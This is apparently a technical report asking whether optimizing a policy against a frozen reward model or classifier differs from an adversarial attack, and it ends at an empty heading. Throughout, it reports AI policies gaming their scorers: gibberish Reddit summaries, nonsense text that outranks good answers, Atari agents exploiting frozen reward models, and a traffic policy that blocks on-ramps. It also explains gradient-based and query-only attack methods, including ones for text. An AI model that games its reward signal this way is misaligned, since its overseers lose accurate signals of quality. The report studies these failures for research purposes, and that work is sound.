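# Can Optimization Against a Frozen Classifier Be Distinguished from Adversarial Attack?

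## The question and the terms it needs

Developers often use one trained model to score the output of another process. An image classifier scores pictures against a list of labels. A reward model, used to train chatbots, gives a piece of text a score meant to reflect how much people would like it. A search for high-scoring inputs can find good ones or ones that the model scores too high. Security researchers have studied such errors as attacks on classifiers, and language-model researchers have studied them as a side effect of training. It is not obvious whether the two groups are studying the same phenomenon.

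In one example of an adversarial attack, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the pixels of a photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). To a person, both versions look like the same panda, but the classifier labelled the altered one a gibbon, according to the caption in a later survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017).

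The other example is a text summary. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts by raising the score that a reward model gave its summaries. In some runs they optimized very hard to see how much the reward model could withstand. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with swearing and a "pls". The summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent used nearly the same words. The researchers noted that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

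Goodfellow and colleagues were trying to cause a mistake, whereas Stiennon and colleagues wanted good summaries. The change to the panda is also invisible, while the damage to the summary is easy to see. But in both cases a search pushed the output of a fixed, learned model in a chosen direction and ended at an input for which that output was wrong. The training method worked well under less pressure, producing a fairly small model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time. What, if anything, separates an attack from a training run, and how could an observer tell which of the two had produced a given rise in score?

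### From human comparisons to a frozen scorer

Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, and reinforcement learning needs far more grading than people can supply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) worked around this by training a neural network on people's comparisons of pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, then using the network to grade the system. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions.

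For language models the pair consists of two responses to the same prompt $x$. The reward model $r$ gives each response a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that works much like chess ratings, turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability that a person prefers one response to the other. Training then makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, by minimizing

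$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Only differences count, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out: adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A score therefore has no meaning by itself until someone fixes a zero, which Stiennon and colleagues put at the average of the human-written summaries.

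The loss also doesn't directly constrain scores for responses unlike any that people compared. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons and described the summaries used to train their reward model as covering a relatively narrow range. Within that range, their larger reward model was nearly as accurate as a single human judge, though it visibly favoured longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

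After this stage, developers usually stop updating the reward model and start optimizing against it. This makes it a *frozen scorer*, a learned model (a classifier, a reward model, or a language model acting as judge) whose weights stay fixed while something else is optimized to raise its output. That output is the *proxy score*. *True quality* is what the scorer was built to estimate, as defined by a stated reference.

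What counts as "true" quality depends on the reference, which varies between experiments. Stiennon and colleagues used the judgments of paid labelers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one large reward model in place of human labelers and trained smaller ones to imitate it. This "gold" model surely makes errors about what people like, but the experiment defines its scores as correct. Relative to a given reference, a rise in proxy score is an *improvement* if true quality also rises and an *exploit* if it doesn't.

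### Policies and the KL penalty

A *policy* is a model that assigns probabilities to possible outputs and that developers train to produce higher-scoring ones. For a language model, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, gets a score for each, and adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. It then samples again from the changed policy.

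Left at that, the policy can wander anywhere the scores lead. The usual objective therefore charges for distance from the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before optimization:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

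The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$, measured in nats. A response that has become about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy contributes one nat, and the penalty subtracts $\beta$ from the score for each nat of divergence.

Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Liu and colleagues (2026) still give much the same justification, that without the penalty the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Exploitation is thus already an expected problem in the standard recipe.

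Some current training methods do not fit this description. Liu and colleagues also cover direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where a check on the answer can replace the learned scorer. The comparison with adversarial attack applies most directly when a learned model grades the output.

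### Adversarial examples and threat models

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ (here a change to the pixels, not a reward) that gets the wrong label:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l,\ \ x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

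The last condition only requires the result to remain a valid image of $m$ pixel values. An approximate solver found such a change for every sample tried, on every network studied. In one set of examples, the classifier labeled all of the randomly chosen pictures as ostriches after they were changed.

Szegedy and colleagues found that a classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after they added so much random noise that people could hardly read them, but it got none right after searched-for changes less than a tenth that size. They described the errors as sitting in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. This matters for trained policies too, because a scorer can do well on every ordinary test and still have errors that only a search will find.

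Later papers disagree about what else the definition should include. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the common formal version, in which a misclassified input $x'$ counts if it lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a natural input $x$. They add that the change sometimes need not be small, since disguised malware only has to keep working. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, drop the distance requirement and define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whatever its other properties. By that definition, the gymnastics summary is not an adversarial example, however bad it is, because nobody designed it to fool anything.

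This report's working definition of an *adversarial example* is an input found by search that the scorer misjudges, relative to true quality or the true label. The definition doesn't require a small distance from an original input, because that would exclude most text from a policy, which has no original to stay close to. It also doesn't require intent, because that would settle much of what is in dispute by definition.

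A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, what they may change, what they know about the target, and how freely they may query it. With "white-box" access, the attacker knows the model and all its parameters; with "black-box" access, they can at most send inputs and see results. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computational effort to the list. A success rate means little without a threat model, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point about robots and other physical systems. People don't normally write a threat model for a training run, but it is possible to write one.

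| | Panda image | Gymnastics summary |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label | A higher score, as a stand-in for a better summary |
| What the search changes | The pixels of one image | The weights of the policy, and so its summaries of every post |
| Starting point | A natural photograph | A model fine-tuned on human-written summaries |
| Limit | No pixel moves by more than 0.007 | A price on KL divergence from the starting model |
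| Access to the scorer | Full, including gradients with respect to each pixel | A score for each finished summary |
| Effort | One gradient step | Many rounds of sampling and updating |

The access row makes the policy look like a black-box attacker with a very large query allowance, but the policy can also have what a security researcher would probably call inside knowledge. Stiennon and colleagues started the policy and the reward model from the same kind of fine-tuned model. They also copied the reward model's parameters into the value function, an auxiliary network that predicts reward during training.

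### Why it matters that the scorer is frozen

In both columns of the table, the scorer is fixed while the search runs. Gilmer and colleagues treat the order of moves, and whether the game repeats, as rules of the game. A defender who moves second has a large advantage, because any attack method that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and retrain on. A frozen scorer is a defender that moves first and cannot move again. Once the search reaches an output that the scorer overrates, nothing in the procedure lowers the score, and further updates make similar outputs more common.

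In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine video games. Normally their reward model kept learning during training from new comparisons of the agent's current play. In most runs, a program that read the real game score made these comparisons instead of a human. For the test, they took the finished reward model from the best run on each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* it did much worse, with predicted reward rising while the game score collapsed.

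They found lasting exploitation only with frozen feedback. With live feedback, the annotator can penalize a loophole once it appears often enough in play, though they still saw temporary drops. Christiano and colleagues had seen a milder case in *Pong*. A reward model trained only on early comparisons sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it repeated the same volley endlessly.

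Ibarz and colleagues likened live feedback to adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly generate attacks on the current classifier and train it on them. Goodfellow and colleagues had used this method to cut a digit classifier's error rate on their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the classifier made its remaining errors with high confidence.

These are old results on games and small image models, but the condition they concern still arises. Liu and colleagues still describe fitting a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it as the standard two-stage procedure for language models. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that a reward model fitted in advance tends to be inaccurate away from its training data, which is where optimization will take the policy.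 Developers usually respond by periodically collecting new comparisons, so in practice a scorer is frozen between updates. According to Casper and colleagues, constant updating also causes problems, because features that the reward model overrates gradually fill the feedback data, and the error becomes hard to correct once the policy has stopped producing alternatives.

### Three versions of the question

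Whether anyone can tell optimization from attack depends on what they are allowed to look at.

Suppose an inspector sees only a procedure's objective, limits, access to the scorer and update rule. The table lists several differences in these features, but it is unclear how many are essential. Security researchers count black-box attacks as attacks, so a training run that has access only to scores could still be an attack. The code does not show intent, which Gilmer and colleagues treat as central. If the inspector cannot possibly distinguish optimization from attack on this evidence, it will be because the two procedures are mathematically the same kind of search.

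An inspector might instead see only the outputs and their proxy scores. Anybody can spot the summary from the opening examples, though nobody can spot the altered panda by eye. But a reader who rejects the summary is judging its true quality, which a strict test on outputs could not use. Such a test would have to rely on something else, such as how statistically unusual the outputs are. Researchers built detectors of that sort for images, and Gilmer and colleagues recount how Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them with attacks designed around the detectors. If a detector plays no part in the reward, ordinary training doesn't select for outputs that evade it, so the same tests might work better there. They might also flag good outputs that happen to be new.

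The remaining possibility is that telling the two apart requires a comparison with true quality, by measuring the reference before and after optimization to see whether it rose with the score. This is easy for a classifier, because the altered panda is still a panda. For a reward model, it means collecting the human judgments that the model was meant to replace. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people because collecting enough human labels for an accurate measurement would have been too expensive.

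## The mathematics shared by gradient attacks and policy training

Goodfellow and colleagues used the scorer's gradient to alter the panda image, while the training run that produced the gymnastics summary used only scores. But attackers often have no access to the gradient either, and one of their standard workarounds is the same calculation used to train a policy.

### Three ways to climb a score

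Let $r(x)$ be the proxy score that a frozen scorer gives to an input $x$. (For a reward model, take the prompt as fixed.) The gradient $\nabla r(x)$ lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate of $x$, such as each pixel. An attacker who can compute it repeats the update

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(x_t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla r(x_t))\big).$$

Every coordinate moves by a step of size $\eta$ in whichever direction raises the score. The projection $\Pi_S$ returns the result to the nearest point in the allowed set $S$. If $S$ is a box that keeps every coordinate within $\epsilon$ of its original value, the projection clips any coordinate that has moved farther. The attacker raises the score for the wrong label to cause a particular mistake, or the classifier's loss on the right label if any mistake will do. This method is *projected gradient ascent*, and the panda attack was a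 single step of it with $\eta = \epsilon$.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several small images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss.

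An attacker who can only query the scorer has to estimate the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did so with *natural evolution strategies*. They added random noise to the image many times over, scored each noisy copy, and averaged the noise patterns using the scores as weights. Patterns that happened to raise the score count for more, so the average points uphill. In symbols, with $\delta$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ setting the size of the noise,

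$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x+\sigma\delta)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x+\sigma\delta)\,\delta\big].$$

To see why this holds, call the noisy copy $z = x + \sigma\delta$. Its probability density $p(z)$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|z-x\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. Moving $x$ does not affect the score of any particular $z$, only how likely that $z$ is, so

$$\nabla_x \int r(z)\,p(z)\,dz = \int r(z)\,\nabla_x p(z)\,dz = \mathbb{E}\big[r(z)\,\nabla_x \log p(z)\big],$$

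where the last step uses $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. For this density $\nabla_x \log p(z) = (z-x)/\sigma^2 = \delta/\sigma$, which gives the formula. The scorer's own gradient appears nowhere in it.

Ilyas and colleagues scored each noise pattern together with its negative, which makes the estimate steadier, and used the sign of the estimate in the projected update above. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, they got an ImageNet classifier to give a randomly chosen wrong label to 99.2% of 1,000 test images, using a median of 11,550 queries per image.

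Policy training uses the same trick. The REINFORCE rule, which Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, applies to a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Each update makes the sampled output $y$ more probable in proportion to its score, and Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of the expected score.

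Now suppose the policy is Gaussian, so that its outputs are $y = \theta + \sigma\delta$ and its only weights are the coordinates of its average output. Then $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = (y-\theta)/\sigma^2 = \delta/\sigma$, and REINFORCE becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(\theta+\sigma\delta)\,\delta\big].$$

This is the black-box attacker's formula with $\theta$ in place of $x$. An attacker who estimates a gradient this way is training a simple policy that produces noisy copies of a single image. Recht's survey *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents the same identity, describing random search as REINFORCE with a sampling distribution that shifts without changing shape.

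Ilyas and colleagues took their version of the method from *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which used it to train policies for Atari games and simulated walking. That paper added the noise to a network's weights, and Ilyas and colleagues added it to the pixels instead.

None of this requires the scorer to be linear, or even smooth. If it is smooth, the estimate has another reading, because differentiating inside the average gives

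$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x+\sigma\delta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla r(x+\sigma\delta)\big].$$

So the black-box attacker and the Gaussian policy both follow the white-box attacker's gradient, averaged over points around the current one. As $\sigma$ shrinks, this average approaches the gradient at the current point. When $\sigma$ is large, both methods climb a smoothed version of the score, in which a spike much narrower than the spread of the points nearly disappears.

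### What the missing gradient costs

Because $\delta$ averages to zero, adding a constant to every score leaves the expected update unchanged, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point doesn't affect it. But the constant makes individual estimates noisier. According to *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, subtracting a million from rewards that lay between 0 and 1 makes the search about a million times slower. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline from the scores. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for language models, uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt as the baseline, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

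Even with a good baseline, most of each update is wasted. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) derives that, for a linear reward with $d$ coordinates and $N$ scored samples, the part of the update perpendicular to the gradient is about $\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$ times as long as the part along it. For seven billion weights and 30 samples, that is a factor of about 15,000. The perpendicular part does no harm on a linear reward, because it doesn't change the score.

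Training at that ratio works. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the estimator to all the weights of language models with up to eight billion parameters, using 30 perturbed copies per update. On an arithmetic puzzle, they beat GRPO with every model they tried. Dailey and colleagues then found that for long stretches of such training, all 30 copies can score below the unperturbed model while that model keeps improving. Stepping towards the best of the 30 copies worked less well than using the weighted average. The method is evidently following a slope, as a gradient attack does, and does not depend on finding a copy that outperforms the current model.

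Attackers with more access to the target learn faster and sometimes reach a better final result. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained policies to beat a fixed football-playing agent. The best policies that could observe the agent's internal activations did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box policies did after 50 million, and they stayed ahead. When the task was to get toxic text from GPT-2, a small language model, the advantage was modest and had disappeared by 150,000 steps. These attackers saw the target's internal state but not its gradient, so the results are only suggestive about the effect of gradient access.

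### What still differs

An image attack changes one input, whereas training changes the weights that produce all of the policy's outputs. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ is taken with respect to these shared weights, so making one response more probable also changes the responses to other prompts. Updates from thousands of posts reinforce a trick that works on all of them and can override one that works on only a single post. This is consistent with the summaries of the fridge and rent posts, which ended up with nearly the same wording. But attackers can also train policies. Casper, Killian and colleagues did so, and described this kind of black-box training as the counterpart of a gradient-free search through a classifier's inputs.

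Where the noise enters can also matter. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes found short strings of nonsense symbols. Perturbing the weights achieved a comparable reward with no KL penalty and no nonsense. They suggest that averaging the reward over many perturbed models discourages tricks that fail when the weights change slightly, though they say direct evidence is still missing. Their reward was also a formula for length, not a learned scorer. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), the two methods reached similar accuracy by changing the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, even though they share an estimator.

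Access to the gradient distinguishes optimization methods more than it distinguishes attack from training, because black-box attackers work without it and some trainers could use it. Williams pointed out that if an output is $y = \mu + \sigma z$, with $z$ random, then derivatives can pass through the sampling step to $\mu$. A policy with continuous outputs, such as images, can therefore learn directly from the gradient of a differentiable scorer.

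The constraints also differ, since gradient attacks usually keep the perturbation within a small box, while policy training usually adds a KL penalty. Casper, Killian and colleagues describe a "subtle" attack in reinforcement learning as a policy whose distribution over actions stays very close to that of a harmless agent, which is roughly what a KL penalty enforces. They knew of no work that made this closeness part of the definition of an adversarial policy.

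Finally, the attacker assumes that the true label stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this by arguing that a classifier should not respond to changes too small for the image format to record. Mądry and colleagues chose their allowed set to capture images that people would see as similar to the original. Under either assumption, an attacker can count any new label within the allowed set as an error without looking at the image. A trainer cannot make a similar assumption, because training is meant to change the quality of the output.

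### When the input is text

Text is made of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), so it can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. A language model turns each token into a vector of numbers, and a scorer has a gradient with respect to those vectors. But a small step along the gradient almost never lands on the vector of a real token.

An attacker can still use the gradient to find promising replacements. If $g$ is the gradient at some position and $e_a$ is the vector of the token there, then swapping in a token with vector $e_b$ should change the score by about $(e_b - e_a)\cdot g$. For a response of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, one gradient calculation is enough to rank about 20 million possible swaps. The ranking is rough because the estimate is only reliable for small changes and a swap is a large one, so the attacker has to run the scorer on a shortlist and keep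 the swaps that actually help.

REINFORCE works with discrete tokens without such a repair, because it differentiates only $\log \pi_\theta(y)$, and the token probabilities vary smoothly with the weights. The parallel with Gaussian noise also holds. For a unit that outputs 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, Williams found that the factor multiplying the score is $(y-p)/(p(1-p))$, which is the output's deviation from its mean divided by its variance, as in the Gaussian case.

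A trainer who sees only scores is therefore at less of a disadvantage with text than with images. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found nonsense that leading reward models rated above GPT-5's answers, using only scores, ordinary GRPO updates and a fixed scrambling of the policy's tokens.

### A scorer with 10,000 irrelevant features

With a linear scorer, it is easy to calculate how much the constraint can matter when everything else is the same. Goodfellow and colleagues also built their explanation of adversarial examples from the linear case.

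Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity is enough to make a model vulnerable to adversarial examples. Earlier researchers had speculated that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks. If a scorer computes $w \cdot x$ and an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to $x$, the score moves by $w \cdot \eta$. If each coordinate can change by at most $\epsilon$, the score rises most when $\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w)$. With $n$ coordinates whose weights have average absolute value $m$, the gain is $\epsilon m n$, so it grows with the number of coordinates even though each one changes by only $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this one-step attack on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the attack is exactly optimal. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

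Now take a scorer with one feature that really measures quality and 10,000 that have nothing to do with it:

$$r(x) = x_0 + 0.01\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{10{,}000}).$$

True quality is $x_0$ alone. An attacker who may move each feature by at most 0.01 raises all of them by 0.01. The real feature contributes $1 \times 0.01 = 0.01$ to the score and the others contribute $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$. The total gain is 1.01, of which about 1% is real. (Moving each feature up or down by 0.01 at random would typically change the score by only about 0.014.)

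Next, let a Gaussian policy with $\sigma = 1$ pursue the same gain. Its reference policy has mean $\theta_0$, and training shifts the mean by $\Delta$. With the new policy's outputs written as $y = \theta_0 + \Delta + \sigma\delta$, the KL divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|y-\theta_0\|^2 - \|y-\theta_0-\Delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\Delta\|^2 + 2\sigma\,\Delta\cdot\delta}{2\sigma^2}\right] = \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

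The way to gain 1.01 with the least KL divergence is therefore the shortest shift with $w \cdot \Delta = 1.01$, which points along $w$. Since $\|w\|^2 = 1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 2$, this shift is $\Delta = (1.01/2)\,w = 0.505\,w$. The real feature rises by 0.505 and each irrelevant one by 0.00505. The KL divergence is $1.01^2/(2 \times 2) \approx 0.26$ nats.

| | Box of size 0.01 | Least KL, σ = 1 |
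|---|---|---|
| Shift in the real feature | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| Shift in each irrelevant feature | 0.01 | 0.00505 |
| Score gained from the real feature | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| Score gained from irrelevant features | 1.00 | 0.505 |
| Total gain in score | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| KL divergence of the same shift in the policy's mean | 0.50 nats | 0.26 nats |

The policy and the attacker used the same scorer with the same gradient and reached the same proxy score, but half of the policy's gain is real, compared with 1% of the attacker's. The policy's solution violates the box constraint because it moves the real feature 50 times the limit. The attacker's solution is possible under the KL penalty, but it incurs a penalty nearly twice as large as the policy's.

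The share of the gain that comes from the real feature doesn't depend on knowing the gradient or on intent. A black-box attacker who estimates the gradient accurately and stays within the box also gets 1% of the gain from the real feature. The earliest attacks, by Szegedy and colleagues, limited the Euclidean length of the change rather than the size of each coordinate. For a Gaussian policy, the KL divergence is that length squared and rescaled, so an attacker under their rule would also get half of the gain from the real feature.

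The figure of 0.26 nats is for a perfect gradient. A policy that learns from samples also drifts perpendicular to the gradient. By the formula of Dailey and colleagues, the drift in one update from 30 samples is about 18 times as long as the useful part. Over many small updates, the useful part accumulates faster than the drift, and after about 10,000 samples in total the two are equally long. The policy has then moved about 0.51 nats for the same expected gain.

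A KL penalty does not guarantee real gains, and the even split depends on the numbers chosen. With a million irrelevant features at the same weight, the real feature's share under the KL penalty falls to 1 part in 101, the same as in the attack. The spread of the reference policy's outputs matters just as much. If feature $i$ varies with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the shift that achieves a given gain with the least KL divergence moves the feature in proportion to $\sigma_i^2 w_i$, so the feature contributes $\sigma_i^2 w_i^2$ to the gain, up to a common factor. That is also its contribution to the variance of the score among the reference policy's outputs. With 10,000 irrelevant features again, but a standard deviation in real quality of 0.1 instead of 1, the real share is also 1 part in 101. In this linear setting, a KL penalty yields real gains to the extent that real quality already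 explains why some of the reference policy's outputs score higher than others.

### Where the linear example fails

Real scorers are not linear, even over the small distances that attacks cover. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of inputs into regions and follow a different linear formula in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports tests in which the original image and its one-step adversarial version lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. Their arithmetic about many small changes adding up may still be roughly right, since a single step along the initial gradient fools these networks, but it cannot be the full account. Mądry and colleagues also found successful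 changes that pointed against the gradient at the original image.

In the linear example, the gain divides in the same proportions however far the search goes. If the scorer instead contains a nonlinear term such as $x_1 x_2$, the reward for raising $x_1$ depends on the current value of $x_2$, so the proportions change during the search. A feature can also improve quality up to a point, then stop helping or do harm, as length does in a summary. Two searches under the same constraint could then reach the same score but quite different quality, depending on where they started.

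The most serious omission in the linear example is overoptimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising after true quality has begun to fall. In the example, half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality, however long the KL-penalized policy trains, so true quality never falls.

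## What separates an improvement from an exploit

In the linear example, the attacker and the policy each gained 1.01 points from the same scorer, but half of the policy's gain was real, compared with 1% of the attacker's. Those figures depend on the example's assumption that true quality is $x_0$. If quality were instead the contribution of the other 10,000 features, the scorer would be the same, but 99% of the attacker's gain would be real.

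Researchers have defined hacking, gaming and adversarial error in several ways, and each definition depends on a similar standard set outside the scorer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) informally describes a solution as gaming an objective if it is valid in some literal sense but misses the designer's intent. Most later definitions replace intent with a second measurement.

### Reversed pairs and reversed policies

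Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, count an attack on a reward model $r$ as successful if it produces two responses to the same prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$, such that

$$r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2) \quad\text{while}\quad r_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < r_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2).$$

The gold reward represents what people actually value. In practice it came from a larger reward model, human annotators, or language models acting as judges. Two similar responses can meet the condition by chance, since a small error can reverse a close ranking. In their synthetic experiments, the researchers therefore also required the attack's response to score above the initial policy's average on the reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below that policy's average on the gold reward.

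This criterion identifies errors in the scorer regardless of how they were found. A reward model that sometimes disagrees with the reference has reversed pairs in its ordinary test data, before any search begins. The criterion also requires quality to fall, so it excludes a response that scores higher with unchanged quality, even though such a response is an exploit under the working definition (a rise in proxy score without a rise in true quality).

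Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies instead of responses. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

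*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* calls a proxy reward and the true reward *unhackable* if a policy change that raises one can never lower the other. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

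The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. If policies may also act at random, unhackable pairs of reward functions become very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a pair is unhackable only if one of the functions is constant or both rank all policies in the same order.

An example with three responses to one prompt shows why this is so demanding. Suppose the scorer gives them 0, 0.5 and 1, and their true qualities are 0, 0.7 and 1. The scorer ranks every pair correctly, so it passes the pairwise criterion. But a policy that gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time has a higher average score than one that always gives the middle response (0.6 against 0.5), and a lower average quality (0.6 against 0.7). A correct ranking is not enough because averages are linear in the probabilities. With a single prompt, a scorer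 that isn't constant avoids this problem only if it equals true quality up to a shift and a positive rescaling.

The theorem still applies when we consider only policies with nearly the highest possible score, or only nearly deterministic ones, because it covers any set that includes all the small variations on some policy. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that result by excluding sets where the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line.

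Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". Under it, an excellent policy with a low score is as damaging as a terrible policy with a high score, although training is unlikely to find the excellent one. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) probably has the useful version for a particular training run. At one point it applies the definition to only two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the proxy. The test is then whether the optimized policy scores higher than the reference policy but does worse.

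### Starting from a reasonable proxy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition of reward hacking should also exclude reward functions that were never sensible proxies. Someone who maximizes the true reward with its sign flipped will get terrible results, but it would be odd to call that hacking. A definition also needs a threshold for how bad the results must be.

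They answer both points by referring to a *base policy*, which for a language model is usually the model before optimization. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

In one traffic simulation, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as cars behave roughly as human drivers do. The optimized policy raised average speed by using its cars to block highway on-ramps, which kept the highway clear but left the cars behind the blockade waiting indefinitely. Human drivers rarely do this, so the correlation between average speed and short commutes broke down. In a language-model experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward, optimization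 without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16.

In the linear example, the share of the policy's gain that was real equalled the share of the score's variance that came from real quality. That share is the square of the correlation between the score and real quality, so when half the gain is real, the correlation is 0.71.

All these criteria depend only on whether quality rises or falls, which can be misleading. In the linear example, the attacker raised true quality slightly, so it produced no reversed pair and no fall below the starting point. The result therefore counts as an improvement, even though nearly all of the gain in score is spurious.

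The share of the score gain that reflects better quality would be more informative, but calculating it requires score and quality to be on the same scale. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines a "proxy gap" as true reward minus proxy reward, which has the same problem. A reward model's zero is arbitrary, so only the change in the gap during training is meaningful, and even that needs a common unit.

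### Explanations that look like attacks

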